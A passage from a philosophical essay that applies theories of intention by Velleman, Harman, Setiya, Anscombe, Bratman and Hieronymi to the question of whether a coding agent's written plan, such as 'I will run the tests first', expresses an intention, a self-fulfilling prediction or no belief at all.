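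Velleman could also reply, using his own word "undertake", that the drive only regulates what people undertake, and nobody undertakes to trip. This gives the right result, but he then has to explain what undertaking something is. If it means starting on something one intends, his explanation of intention is circular. Harman's 1986 account avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a general drive and counts only beliefs that guide action through practical thought as intentions. However, it doesn't explain why those beliefs can guide action.

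The reply about changing one's expectation seems the most promising of these, but it makes the drive weaker than Velleman's early statements suggest. The drive then mainly keeps people from doing things they do not expect to do, as in the kitchen, and does little to make them do everything they expect to do.

### Why intentions must be consistent

Cognitivists also claim that their view explains why intentions must be consistent, while rival views have to assume it. Someone who knows that she can do only one of two things can rationally want to do both, but it is irrational for her to intend both. According to Harman, if she intended both, she would believe that she was going to do two things she knows she cannot both do. On this account, the requirement that intentions be consistent is the requirement that beliefs be consistent. It doesn't apply to desires, because wanting to do something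 doesn't involve believing that one will.

Some cognitivists extend this to means and ends. Suppose a programmer intends to release her software on Friday and knows she must fix a bug first, but neither intends to fix it nor believes she will. She is failing to believe something that plainly follows from her other beliefs.

Bratman doubts that this explains enough. The programmer could complete her beliefs by predicting that she will fix the bug, perhaps because she knows her manager will nag her into it. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but she would still not intend the means her plan requires. Harman's rule against predicting decisions that one could make now would forbid this prediction. But the rule requires more than consistency among beliefs, so the cognitivist has had to add a further requirement.

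Bratman's example of a forgetful cyclist raises a different difficulty. She intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that she will, but it would be irrational for her also to intend to ride straight home without stopping. A conflict between beliefs doesn't explain why. Holton suggests that a person who only partly believes that she will act may have only a partial intention, and that partial intentions need not fit together so strictly. He also points out that the argument from consistency needs only weak cognitivism, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't support Velleman's stronger claim that an intention is a belief.

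### The coding agent, condition by condition

The table extends Velleman's conditions from people to the coding agent, and adds the general motive that is supposed to make the expectation effective.

| Condition | Person who intends to stay awake | Insomniac | Agent that writes "I will run the tests first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it | Yes | Yes | The sentence is about the future, but it is disputed whether anything believes it |
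| The expectation helps to bring it about | Yes | Yes, through worry | Yes, if the plan raises the chance of the action |
| A desire for it motivates the expectation | Yes, she has an essay to finish | No | None is evident |
| The expectation represents itself as working in this way | Yes, perhaps not consciously | Only in part, since no desire motivates it | Not in the words of the plan |
| General motive | Desire for self-knowledge, or a sub-personal aim | Not needed | A trained tendency to continue text coherently |

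The agent best meets the requirement that the expectation affect what it does, at least if its plans steer it as strongly as in the earlier example. An agent whose plans didn't affect its actions would be more like Anna.

A language model's tendency to continue text coherently is a fairly good match for Velleman's sub-personal aim. In the documents that a model learns from, someone who writes that she will run the tests first often goes on to run them. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to do what it has said it will do, and we don't need to assume that it wants to. Harman describes something similar in people, where someone who forgets the purpose of a small task halfway through will often infer an aim from what she is doing and then finish. The match is imperfect because Velleman's aim is to know what one is doing, while the model's training rewards only the right continuation,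 which may not be to do what one said. If the context reads like the diary of a man who never keeps his resolutions, the most coherent continuation of "tomorrow I will run the tests" may be another day without tests.

The desire condition is much harder to meet. The user wants a working program, but her desire is not the agent's. The agent's own desire might come from training that rewards a model for completing tasks, which may make useful plans more likely. The agent would then write "I will run the tests first" partly because similar plans had led to success. Whether this history gives the agent a desire depends on what a desire is, and the plan text alone can't settle that. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* tries to reduce desires to beliefs. If that worked, the agent would need another belief in place of the desire, and it is no clearer that it has one.

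Something close to epistemic freedom carries over quite well to language models. In the earlier example, whichever of the two plans the agent writes, it will probably begin with the step the plan puts first. The customer in the restaurant is in the same position, except that she says "salad" because she would like salad, whereas a random draw chose between the agent's plans. A person asked about the card in the box might be unable to settle on a colour, while a language model would just produce one.

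The agent does not state that its plan will have any effect, so it does not explicitly represent its expectation as self-fulfilling. Harman's answer about children suggests that it might not have to, if it treats the plan as what will get the tests run. The agent could also write, "I am writing this plan so that I will follow it." That sentence has the right content, but anyone who doubted that the agent believed its plan would also doubt that it believed this sentence.

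### "I will probably get this wrong"

Suppose the agent is about to do a long calculation and writes, "I will probably get this wrong." This sentence also goes into the context, and it may help make itself true, because in ordinary documents such remarks often come before mistakes. If the agent would have got the calculation wrong 20% of the time, it might now get it wrong 30% of the time.

For people, the difference between this sentence and "I will run the tests" is easy to explain. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. On Velleman's account, the player who throws the match expects to lose because she wants to, perhaps for money. The other player may lose partly because her expectation made her nervous, just as the insomniac's expectation keeps him awake, but she does not intend to lose.

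A person can also prove such a prediction wrong. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes someone who thinks of calling his mother on Mother's Day but predicts, from past calls, that he will say something cruel. It may be right for him not to call, but there is also something evasive about relying on the prediction, because he could call and be kind. The agent that expects to get its calculation wrong could likewise check each step. A model might well do so, since careful writers often check their work after saying that they expect to make a mistake.

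The language model conditions on both sentences when it generates what comes next. Experiments that vary the text can measure how strongly each sentence affects the output, but a stronger effect would not turn a prediction into an intention. The insomniac's belief that he will not sleep may be very effective at keeping him awake, yet he does not intend to stay awake. For Velleman, "I will run the tests" expresses an intention only if it also came from a desire to run them. If neither sentence came from such a desire, then each is at most a prediction that helps make itself true, like the insomniac's belief.

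## Setiya: know-how turns the belief into knowledge

Harman and Velleman think someone may decide to run the tests without good evidence that she will, because deciding gives her that evidence. The philosopher Kieran Setiya agrees that her intention is a kind of belief and that she can form it without prior evidence. But he thinks she may form it because she knows how to run tests, and that evidence she will have only afterwards can't justify forming it.

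### A belief that guides what one does

Setiya presented his theory of intention in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). On this theory, as Holmen (2011) explains in *Ethics and the Nature of Action*, an intention is a "desire-like belief" about what one is doing and why. When a woman walks to the pharmacy because it closes at six, her intention is roughly this belief:

*I am hereby walking to the pharmacy because I believe that it closes at six.*

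The word "hereby" makes the belief refer to itself, as in Harman's theory. The belief is desire-like because it moves her to walk and keeps her on course. Setiya's theory therefore avoids Bratman's promiscuity problem, as Harman's 1986 account does, but neither explains why some beliefs can move people.

Anscombe observed that the question "Why?" applies to what people do intentionally, and that people know what they are doing intentionally. Setiya wants to explain why these two observations go together. The woman's belief covers both because it includes her action and her reason. She doesn't have to think the reason is a good one. Holmen objects that children under three may lack the concept of a belief, and Harman faced much the same difficulty.

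### Carbon copies and a numb hand

In *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (2022), Kirley calls Davidson's man with the carbon paper the most famous counterexample to the claim that people always know what they are doing intentionally. Replacing "know" with "believe" doesn't save the claim, because the man doesn't believe that he is making ten copies either. But he does believe that he is pressing hard on the paper, and he is pressing hard in order to make the copies. In 2007 Setiya therefore required only that a person who acts intentionally be doing something intentionally "in the belief that he is doing it" (quoted in *A Counterexample to Setiya*, 2009). The man meets this requirement by pressing hard, but wouldn't meet it by merely trying to make copies.

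Some philosophers reply that perhaps the man does know he is making ten copies. Someone can be crossing a road even if a car hits her halfway, and likewise he can be making ten copies even if his first attempt fails. Setiya notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Intention*, that this reply works less well for beliefs about what one will do.

His own second example is harder for the 2007 principle. A patient is recovering from paralysis and isn't sure whether he can clench his fist yet. With his hand behind his back and numb from an anaesthetic, he tries, and the fist closes. He seems to have clenched it intentionally, though he didn't believe that he was clenching it. The man with the carbon paper was at least sure that he was pressing. The patient clenches his fist directly, and doesn't seem to do it by means of any other action that he believes he is performing.

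In "Practical Knowledge" (2008), Setiya weakened the condition so that someone who intends to do something must either believe he will do it or be more confident of it than he would otherwise be. The patient might think there is a 30% chance that his fist is closing. He meets the weaker condition because he would put the chance near zero if he weren't trying. According to Levy's *Why Cognitivism?*, Setiya also allows for cases like the carbon copies, where the belief is about the means.

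*A Counterexample to Setiya* presents another case against the 2007 version. Jesse has to demonstrate his thought-controlled prosthetic arm to a panel. An anonymous letter warns him that the researchers will secretly move the arm by remote control whenever he is about to act. The letter is false, but Jesse suspends judgement about it. Someone throws him a ball and he catches it, apparently intentionally, without believing that he is the one catching it. One reader replied that Jesse must believe it a little, or he wouldn't try. Setiya's later, weaker version requires roughly that, so it seems to handle this case too. If Jesse gives the letter a 50% chance of being true, deciding to catch the ball raises his confidence that he himself is catching it from almost nothing to about 50%.

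The weaker condition cannot define intention, because someone who buys a lottery ticket is more confident of winning than she would otherwise be but doesn't intend to win. Levy points out that the condition also makes it harder to see how intending could amount to knowing, since a patient who gives his fist a 30% chance of closing doesn't know that it is closing. Setiya later answers that the will is a capacity to know what one is doing, and that circumstances can interfere with it. Numbness and doubt leave the patient with a partial belief, where a healthy person would have knowledge.

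### The horse race

Setiya's argument against Velleman compares deciding with betting on a horse. Suppose you know that a benevolent spirit makes whatever you believe about the winner of a race come true. If you believe that Bucephalus will win, he will, and the same goes for Malabar. You have money on Bucephalus.

You have a motive to believe that Bucephalus will win, whereas nothing favoured any colour in Langton's example of the card in the box. Most people would still think it unreasonable to believe this merely because you want the money, even though the belief would come true and you would then have excellent evidence for it. Holmen points out that what you know about the spirit supports a win by Malabar just as much as a win by Bucephalus.

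Velleman's customer is in the same position with the salad and the soup. If she is entitled to believe that she will have the salad, you seem equally entitled to believe in Bucephalus. Setiya concludes that Velleman has left something out.

### Knowing how

He has left out know-how, according to Setiya. The customer knows how to order a salad, whereas you don't know how to make a horse win. Setiya argues that someone who does a thing intentionally either knows how to do it or does it by doing other things that she knows how to do. The second possibility covers a man who has to defuse a bomb and has no idea which wire to cut. He cuts the red one, and the timer stops. He didn't know how to defuse the bomb, but he defused it intentionally by cutting a wire, which he did know how to do.

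Setiya suggests that if people always have know-how when they act intentionally, it can also justify the beliefs that their intentions involve. Normally a person should not form a belief without prior evidence, but she may do so when she uses her knowledge of how to do something in forming an intention to do it. When she then does it, her success is her own achievement, and she can also take credit for the truth of her belief. You could not take such credit for your belief about Bucephalus, because the spirit made it true. The man with the bomb could not take credit either if he had been sure from the start that he would stop the timer.

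A defender of Velleman might answer that, with the spirit's help, you do know how to make a horse win, since you only have to believe that it will. But this answer treats believing as something you can do at will to get a result, and few people think they can form beliefs that way. Setiya has to explain why forming an intention is any different, since on his view it is also forming a belief.

### Paul's objection and Setiya's reply

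Sarah Paul replied to Setiya in "Intention, Belief, and Wishful Thinking" (2009). She argued that people form intentions just when they lack sufficient evidence about what they will do, because with enough evidence they would not need to decide. Yet someone who decides to go for a walk isn't being irrational. If her decision were a belief, it would be open to Grice's charge of wishful thinking, and Paul denies that know-how would answer that charge. Holmen thinks Paul's claim about evidence is too strong, since a person of fixed habits can have the evidence and still deliberate.

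The horse race example supports this objection. A woman who knows how to walk to the park also knows how to stay at home and read. Her know-how is the same whichever she decides to do, so it doesn't make the walk more likely than the reading, just as the spirit's powers didn't favour either horse.

Setiya's reply, "Practical Knowledge Revisited" (2009), keeps the claim that know-how justifies the belief without being evidence for it. The woman decides on the walk for practical reasons, such as wanting fresh air, and her know-how entitles her to form the belief that comes with the decision. Setiya also dropped his 2008 requirement that she know she will take the walk if she intends to, because he now thought know-how was enough. Holmen points out that this change weakens Setiya's case against Anscombe's original claim. Part of the case was that a person who is unsure of her ability can act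 intentionally without knowing what she is doing. If know-how alone justifies her belief, perhaps she does know what she is doing.

Paul cannot base her objection on a rule that every belief needs prior evidence, because people usually know what they believe without inferring it from anything, as Setiya observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Paul and Setiya dispute whether such knowledge can extend beyond a person's own mind to what she does. According to *What we know when we act*, Paul thinks the knowledge that a person infers from her intention is useful but is not what distinguishes intentional action, so she can accept that people sometimes act intentionally without it.

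Setiya's reply works better for what a person is doing now than for what she will do later. Bratman's forgetful cyclist knows how to stop at a bookstore, but that isn't enough to justify confidence that she will stop, because she knows that she tends to ride past. How confident she should be depends on how reliably she carries out her intentions, which she learns from experience. Paul's inference has a similar premise, that the person rarely forgets such errands. Setiya can say that the cyclist becomes somewhat more confident by intending to stop, but her know-how doesn't determine how much more confident she should be.

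### Two agents with the same plan

Setiya's account is about people, but it distinguishes between two coding agents that most of the earlier tests would treat alike. Both agents write, "I will run the tests with the command *runtests*."

The first agent's project has that command, and the agent can cope when things go wrong. If a file is missing, it finds the file, and if another project uses a different command, it uses that one. The second agent's model made up the command's name, and the agent can't run the tests any other way. The command works in its project only because an engineer happened to save a test script called *runtests* that morning. Both agents issue the command, and the tests run.

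Each agent's sentence helped bring about what it described. If we assume that both agents also believed their sentences, Setiya could say that the first agent knew it would run the tests, while the second was lucky, like the man who cut the red wire. The second agent may even have run the tests intentionally, since it knew how to issue a command, but its plan came true because of a name that an engineer happened to choose. This distinction gives Setiya's account an advantage over any theory based only on whether a prediction brings about its own truth.

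The first agent's know-how might simply be a stable ability. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) defends a qualified form of the view, which goes back to Gilbert Ryle, that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. An engineer could test for a stable ability by renaming the command, moving the test files or breaking the installation. If the first agent got the tests to run in 19 of 20 such variations and the second in only one, that would show that only the first has the ability.

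Other philosophers say that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about how to do it. A ski instructor, for example, may know how to do a stunt that she can no longer perform. Language models often have something like this know-how without the ability. A model can explain in detail how to use a debugger, a program for finding faults, when it has no debugger. If it then wrote "I will use the debugger" and somehow succeeded, being able to give that explanation would not entitle it to credit. Setiya sides with Ryle. In "Knowing How" (2012) he starts from simple actions such as clenching a fist, which a healthy person does without following any method. He argues that knowing how to do them can't consist in knowing facts about a method.

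For Setiya, though, people show know-how when they carry out an intention. The 19 successes show that the agent can do what its plan describes, but not that writing the plan was forming an intention. If it wasn't, there is no belief for the know-how to turn into knowledge.

The weaker condition about confidence doesn't fill this gap. Suppose an engineer asks the agent, before and after it writes its plan, how likely it is to run the tests first. A higher answer the second time wouldn't show that the agent had formed an intention, because the engineer would also become more confident on reading the plan, without intending to run the tests. Setiya also requires the belief to guide the action, and the agent's answer might play no part in what it does next.

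### Knowing one's limits

Setiya dropped the requirement that people know their own abilities, which made it easier for an agent's belief to count as knowledge. Lillehammer, reviewing Setiya's collection *Practical Knowledge* (2017), considers a swimmer who dives into the sea and reaches the shore. She need not be able to say what keeps her afloat or exactly how well she swims. Her abilities make her belief "safe", which roughly means that she could not easily have been wrong. A coding agent could likewise know how to run tests without having an accurate list of its abilities.

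An agent still seems to need some sensitivity to its limits. Suppose an agent would write "I will use the debugger" whether or not it had one. On a machine with a debugger, it would usually be right. But if half the machines it works on lack one, it could easily have been wrong, so its belief isn't safe even when it is true. People rarely have this problem with familiar abilities, because their sense of what they can do limits what they intend. The philosopher Annette Baier thought that people can only properly intend things they can do. Someone who knows no Spanish may wish to address the meeting in Spanish, but she can hardly intend to. Nothing comparable prevents a language model from writing "I will address the meeting in Spanish", whether or not it can.

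An engineer could test for this sensitivity by removing the debugger, leaving signs of its absence in the context, and reading the next plan. If the agent plans to look for the fault by printing the program's values instead, it is adjusting its plans to what it can do, even if it never mentions its limits. If it still writes "I will use the debugger", its earlier plans came true only because someone had installed one.

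## Anscombe, Bratman and Hieronymi: deciding is not predicting

Harman, Velleman and Setiya agree that a woman's decision to run the tests is, at least in large part, a belief about what she will do, though they disagree about what entitles her to that belief. Anscombe, Michael Bratman and Pamela Hieronymi each give reasons to think that deciding to do something differs from predicting that one will do it, even when making the prediction would cause it to come true. Their accounts are also about people, not language models.

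### The cause of what it understands

A person's intention can cause what she intended without her doing it intentionally, as Mabel's did when she ran over Ted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Similarly, an agent told to crash a test server might write a plan so long that it fills the server's disk and crashes the server before the agent takes its first step. The plan would have made itself true, but the agent would not have carried it out.

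Philosophers who think of intentions as causes reply that an intention must cause the action in the right way, for instance by guiding it throughout. Others doubt that anyone can say what the right way is. Anscombe avoids this difficulty because she doesn't explain intentional action by something that comes before it and produces it. She borrowed Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", while ordinary knowledge comes from the things known. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, stresses that "cause" here means formal cause, which is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. If you drink your coffee without noticing, you aren't drinking it intentionally. Knowing that you are drinking it is part of what makes the drinking intentional, rather than an earlier event that causes it.

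Anscombe's man who directs a building project he cannot see has knowledge of this kind. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, points out that the director must settle what the workers do next at every stage. By contrast, someone who only imagined a house could describe the roof first, then the windows and then the foundations. The workers do the lifting, but their lifting amounts to building this house because of the director's orders.

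In a simpler example, Anscombe writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. A critic may say she knows only that, if the chalk is working, she is writing those words. Özaltun replies that this would make her a bystander whose picture of the blackboard happens to match it. She knows what is on the board if the chalk works, and if it fails, she doesn't know what she is writing because she isn't writing anything. This seems right about her claim, which is simply that the words are there. But it doesn't explain why her claim is knowledge rather than a lucky guess when the chalk could easily have failed.

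Plan text can organise an agent's work somewhat as the director's orders organise the workers'. An agent might run the tests to check the installation, to find existing failures or to confirm a repair. If it has written "I will run the tests first, to see which already fail", it is running them to find existing failures. But an engineer could attach the same words to the command a day later, and they would describe it equally well. The plan does more than label the command only if it determines the order and purpose of later steps, as when the agent saves the list of failures to compare with the results after the edit.

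Anscombe also thought that when what someone does differs from what she intends, the fault may lie in the act. In Campbell's example, you think you are drinking your own coffee and learn that the cup is someone else's. You put it down and pick up your own, rather than just correcting your belief and drinking on. Similarly, an agent might plan to test a program's payment code but run the tests for its shipping code by mistake. It could then correct its notes to say that it tested shipping, or it could run the payment tests. Running the payment tests would be evidence that the agent treats its plan as a standard for what it does, but only weak evidence if the user had asked for those tests anyway.

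### Knowledge without belief

Most philosophers assume that anyone who knows something also believes it. This makes Anscombe's view puzzling, because a belief that doesn't match the facts is mistaken, even if the performance was also at fault. Campbell's solution is that practical knowledge involves an intention where ordinary knowledge involves a belief. She builds on the philosopher John Hyman's proposal that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. Someone who knows that the pangolin is endangered can donate money for that reason, partly because she believes it is endangered. If a friend asks Campbell why she is checking her wallet and she says, "Because I am going to the bar," she is using that fact as a reason. Campbell thinks that her intention to go makes this possible, and that no belief is needed.

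By Anscombe's test her words express an intention, since she would justify them by saying that she wants another drink. If she meets her housemate on the way and absent-mindedly walks home with her, Campbell thinks she will say "I meant to go", not that she believed she was going because the evidence pointed that way. This second argument is less convincing, since "I thought I was going to the bar" is also a natural thing to say. Campbell also sets aside knowledge of what one will do later, which is the kind the agent's plan would have to express.

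Her view might allow an agent to know what it will do without believing anything. After writing its plan, the coding agent could start a database because it is going to run the tests and the tests need one. But Hyman requires the fact itself to be the agent's reason. In one of his examples, Henry watches a recording of McEnroe winning last year's Wimbledon final, mistakes it for this year's, and concludes that his brother has won a bet. McEnroe is in fact winning again, but Henry's reason is only that he believes McEnroe has won. The coding agent could be in a similar position, because an agent that never ran tests might also start the database if an engineer inserted "I will run the tests first" into its context.

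### Plans that settle a question

Bratman starts from what people use intentions for, rather than from knowledge, and says they use them to plan. Nobody can work out what to do afresh at every moment, so people settle some things in advance and arrange the rest around them. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, largely accept this part of his theory. Their example is Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February. She arranges to meet friends there and not in New York, and books a bike tour to Versailles. If she only wanted to be in Paris, however badly, it would not be irrational for her to make no arrangements.

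Petra's intention settles whether to go, rules out a ski trip that week and leaves her to work out how to get there. It also resists reconsideration, so she doesn't reopen the question whenever she sees a cheap flight to somewhere else. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* treats intentions as distinctive states of mind, rather than combinations of desires and beliefs, because they have this role.

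A plan can have this role even if the planner doesn't believe she will carry it out. Bratman's forgetful cyclist may leave room in her bag for a book, though she doubts she will remember to stop at the bookstore. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that people can reasonably take something for granted in one context without believing it.

Plan text could play most of the role Bratman gives to intentions without giving the agent knowledge of what it will do. Suppose the agent completes only 40% of the plans it writes, because it tends to lose track of them after a long series of error messages. While it keeps to a plan, it reasons from that plan. It installs the software that the tests need, and it ignores a suggestion to delete the configuration file because it is going to edit that file. If it happens to complete the whole plan, it has done what it planned,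 but it didn't know at the outset that it would. Similarly, a cyclist who happens to remember to stop at the bookstore didn't know beforehand that she would.

An engineer could test whether a plan resists reconsideration by telling the agent that editing first would save ten seconds. If this remark changes the order of the steps in half of the runs when it comes before the plan, but in only a tenth when it comes after, the plan resists reconsideration as Bratman says intentions do. A random draw may have selected the plan, but this matters less to Bratman than to Velleman, because Bratman holds that people can decide between two options when neither is better, as Petra might between two equally good flights. But he also takes intention to involve desire, and a plan can organise an agent's work without showing that the agent wants anything.

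Resistance to reconsideration can also make people stick to bad plans. If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, a foolish choice could become justified just because the person had made it, so Bratman denies that intentions are extra reasons of this kind. He originally defended sticking to plans by arguing that it helps people get what they want in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this leaves it unclear why someone should stick to a plan on an occasion when doing so is worse. This is a practical problem for a language model, since a poor plan stays in the context and the model may follow it partly because it is there.

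### Whether I will, and whether to

According to Hieronymi, a player who expects to lose a match and a player who throws it have answered different questions. The first has answered whether she will lose, which anyone could ask about her, using evidence such as her opponent's strength. The second has answered whether to lose, which only she can settle, based on what she sees as reasons to lose.

Hieronymi uses a thought experiment to show that predicting what you will do, however confidently, is not deciding to do it. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. That belief won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, the scientists must make you decide to walk, and you will decide by thinking of something in favour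 of it, such as the sunshine. Until then, you can be certain that you will decide to walk without having decided.

Being certain what you will do doesn't prevent you from deciding to do it, either. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement, but you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. You can go on believing her while you make up your mind. This counts against Paul's claim that people form intentions just when they lack sufficient evidence about what they will do. It also suggests that deciding doesn't require Velleman's epistemic freedom. You need only regard what happens as depending on your decision, and you can do that while certain what the decision will be.

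The coding agent's predictions, unlike yours about the walk, can help cause its actions. But Hieronymi's distinction holds even when predictions have effects. If the scientists' announcement were enough to make your legs move, you would be walking without having decided to.

Hieronymi also rejects the inferentialist idea that people work out what they will do from how reliably they carry out their decisions. She suggests that people have what the philosopher Tyler Burge might call a "default entitlement" to rely on their own agency. A woman can go straight from her reasons for taking a walk to a view of the future in which she takes one, until something shows her to be wrong. A bad record can remove this entitlement, but she doesn't need a good record to have it. People trust their eyes in the same way, without checking them first, and stop when they learn that the light is misleading.

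It is unclear whether such an entitlement extends to a language model. If it does, an agent that completes 40% of its plans would presumably lose the entitlement once it read its record. An agent with the same record would keep the entitlement if it had never seen that record, which seems too generous.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks that even a bad record need not change what a person believes she will do, if the matter is up to her. When someone has failed to quit smoking five times, her friends may take this as evidence that she will fail again, but she can take it as evidence of how hard quitting will be and stay away from bars. Hieronymi agrees that a person should plan for the difficulty, but thinks that past failures may also support a prediction. Hieronymi's Professor Procrastinate knows that if he accepts a review he won't write it, and she thinks it would be better for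 him to decline than simply to resolve to do it this time. She seems right about the professor, because an editor who relied on his resolve would probably never get the review.

### A test by kinds of reason

The difference between reasons for acting and evidence suggests a way to find out what an agent's plan responds to. Suppose the agent normally plans to run the tests first. Before it writes its plan, an engineer adds one of these sentences to its context:

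1. "Running the tests erases the customer database."
2. "In 90 of your last 100 runs, you edited the file before running any tests."

The warning about the database is a reason not to run the tests, though it contains no information about what the agent has done. The record of past runs is evidence that the agent will edit first, but not a reason to do so. If the plan is like a decision, it should change in response to the warning but not the record. The record should change the plan if the plan is an estimate of the agent's own behaviour.

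The warning alone doesn't show whether the plan is a decision or a prediction. Someone who knew that the agent was careful with data would read the warning and predict that it would leave the tests alone, so a plan that changed in response could still be a prediction. The agent might also take the 90 runs in the record as a hint that editing first works well. The engineer can prevent this by adding, "and each time a reviewer said that you should have run the tests first." The evidence now suggests that the agent will edit first, while the reasons favour running the tests. An agent that is deciding what to do should write "I will run the tests first", and might add a safeguard, such as asking the harness to lock the file until the tests finish. An agent that is predicting its own behaviour should write "I will probably edit the file first."

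The same test distinguishes a plan from a prediction such as "I will probably get this wrong". The agent should become more likely to write that sentence after reading that it has got similar calculations wrong. Reading that a wrong answer would please the user should make no difference, unless the agent starts planning to give one.

In the case with the reviewers, a well-trained coding agent would probably plan to run the tests first, though this is a guess. If it did, its plans would be responses to reasons for acting, not forecasts from its record. It would be harder to show that these were the agent's own reasons, because engineers' written plans also respond to reasons for acting, and a model that has learned from their documents would tend to write plans that do the same.

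### The cognitivists' answer

Donald Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that reasons for intending to do something usually differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler accept this difference but think that predictions and intentions are both beliefs, held on different grounds. On their view, a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" believes that he will fail, whether he is making a prediction or expressing an intention. The prediction is based on evidence, and the intention on the apparent value of failing.

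They support this with the case of Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding because she would like to share a hotel room. She is asking what will happen, and Daniel answers by considering what the trip would cost and whether he would enjoy it. If his decision to go is itself his belief that he will go, it is easy to see how those considerations can answer her question. Anyone who separates the decision from the belief has to explain how Daniel gets from one to the other. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, also argues that beliefs about what we will do can come from practical reasoning without resting on evidence. When an action is up to us, he says, we do not have to predict it from our intention.

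Marušić and Schwenkler add that their view does not cover beliefs that come true merely because someone holds them. This excludes the insomniac's belief, which doesn't rest on any value he sees in staying awake. Likewise, the agent's plan may affect whether the tests run first, but that alone doesn't make the matter up to the agent in their sense. The agent would have to settle it by reasoning about what is worth doing. This concedes a good deal to Anscombe and Hieronymi, since it makes an intention's reasons essential to it, rather than its power to make itself true.

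Bratman's forgetful cyclist remains a difficulty. Marušić and Schwenkler reply, much as Holton does, that intentions can be partial. This fits their example of Annie, who hasn't quite made up her mind and says she intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. It fits the cyclist less well, because she has made up her mind and doubts only her memory. They also allow an intention to have unstated conditions, as when Petra intends to fly to Paris unless a volcano erupts. The cyclist might intend to stop if she remembers. But she would count forgetting as a failure to do what she intended, while Petra would not fault herself if an eruption kept her from flying.

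Partial intentions would also explain why people tend to say "I intend to" when they are not sure enough to say "I will". An agent could choose its words in the same way. If it completes 95 of 100 plans, it might reasonably write "I will run the tests first". If it completed only 40, "I intend to run the tests first" would be more accurate, because "I will" would overstate how likely it was to do so.

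## The sceptical view: the plan steers the output but nobody believes it

A sceptic can accept that an agent might match the confidence it expresses to its track record, as a careful person would, and still deny that the agent is ever confident or unsure. To the sceptic, a plan in the context is only more text that shifts the probabilities of the model's next words, and is no more a belief than a recipe card is.

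The comparison works up to a point. A card that reads "You will chop the onions first" is about the future, and it helps to make itself true, because a card with the steps in another order would lead to a different dinner. But even if the card is right every evening, it has no beliefs. It therefore lacks the belief that cognitivists require of an intention, whereas even an insomniac believes that he will stay awake, though he doesn't intend to. Perhaps the agent's "I will run the tests first" comes with no belief either.

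But a recipe card affects dinner only because a cook reads it, and cooks have beliefs. So the sceptic has to show that nothing with beliefs reads the coding agent's plan. If there is a belief, it might lie in the written sentence, in the numbers the model computes from it, in the character the model is portraying, or in the whole system of model, tools and notes.

### Whether the plan means anything

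Some philosophers go further and deny that the plan even means that the tests will run. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes that she means a baseball bat. Most people would say that her statement was false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant.

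Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a conscious intention, only that Sita's thought about an animal explains her words. They argue that nothing similar explains a model's words, because the model receives the same number for "bat" whichever kind of bat is meant, its training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and a partly random draw picks each token. If they are right, the agent's plan is a meaningless string, so it can't come true and can't be a self-fulfilling prediction.

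The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks. "Bat" starts out as the same numbers in every sentence, but self-attention then adds information from the words before it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan plays" combines the two names into a representation of the athlete and retrieves "basketball" from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the resulting numbers are also open to many interpretations, but so are the firings of Sita's neurons, considered on their own.

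Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the claim that meaning needs the right intention. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The message meant a test on a patient, although the doctor had no patient in mind.

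Stone and Stojnić still doubt that chatbots intend to communicate. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score well, and nothing guarantees that the scoring favours texts expressing any particular claim. The sceptic can therefore take a better position than the radical one, which is that the plan means the tests will run first, as the recipe card means the onions come first, without anyone meaning it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a theory which gives a model's words meaning would not justify attributing mental states to the model.

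### The sentence and the numbers computed from it

The written plan has some features of a belief. It has the right content, it lasts from step to step, and it affects what happens later. It has no effect while no model is processing it, but a woman's belief that she has a dentist's appointment on Friday also has very little effect for most of the week.

Her belief, however, is available to her whenever something bears on it, such as an invitation to lunch on Friday. The sentence has an effect only when a model processes it, and the effect depends on the model. At most, the sentence records a belief that something else holds. An engineer could paste it into a thousand contexts or print it and leave it in a drawer, and it would be odd to think that she had given the agent more beliefs or put one in the drawer.

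The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, are a more promising place to look. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of activation that stood for "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the first word of the line, and it steered the line towards that ending. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the pattern performs essential functions of an intention, since it comes before the action, directs it and helps cause the result.

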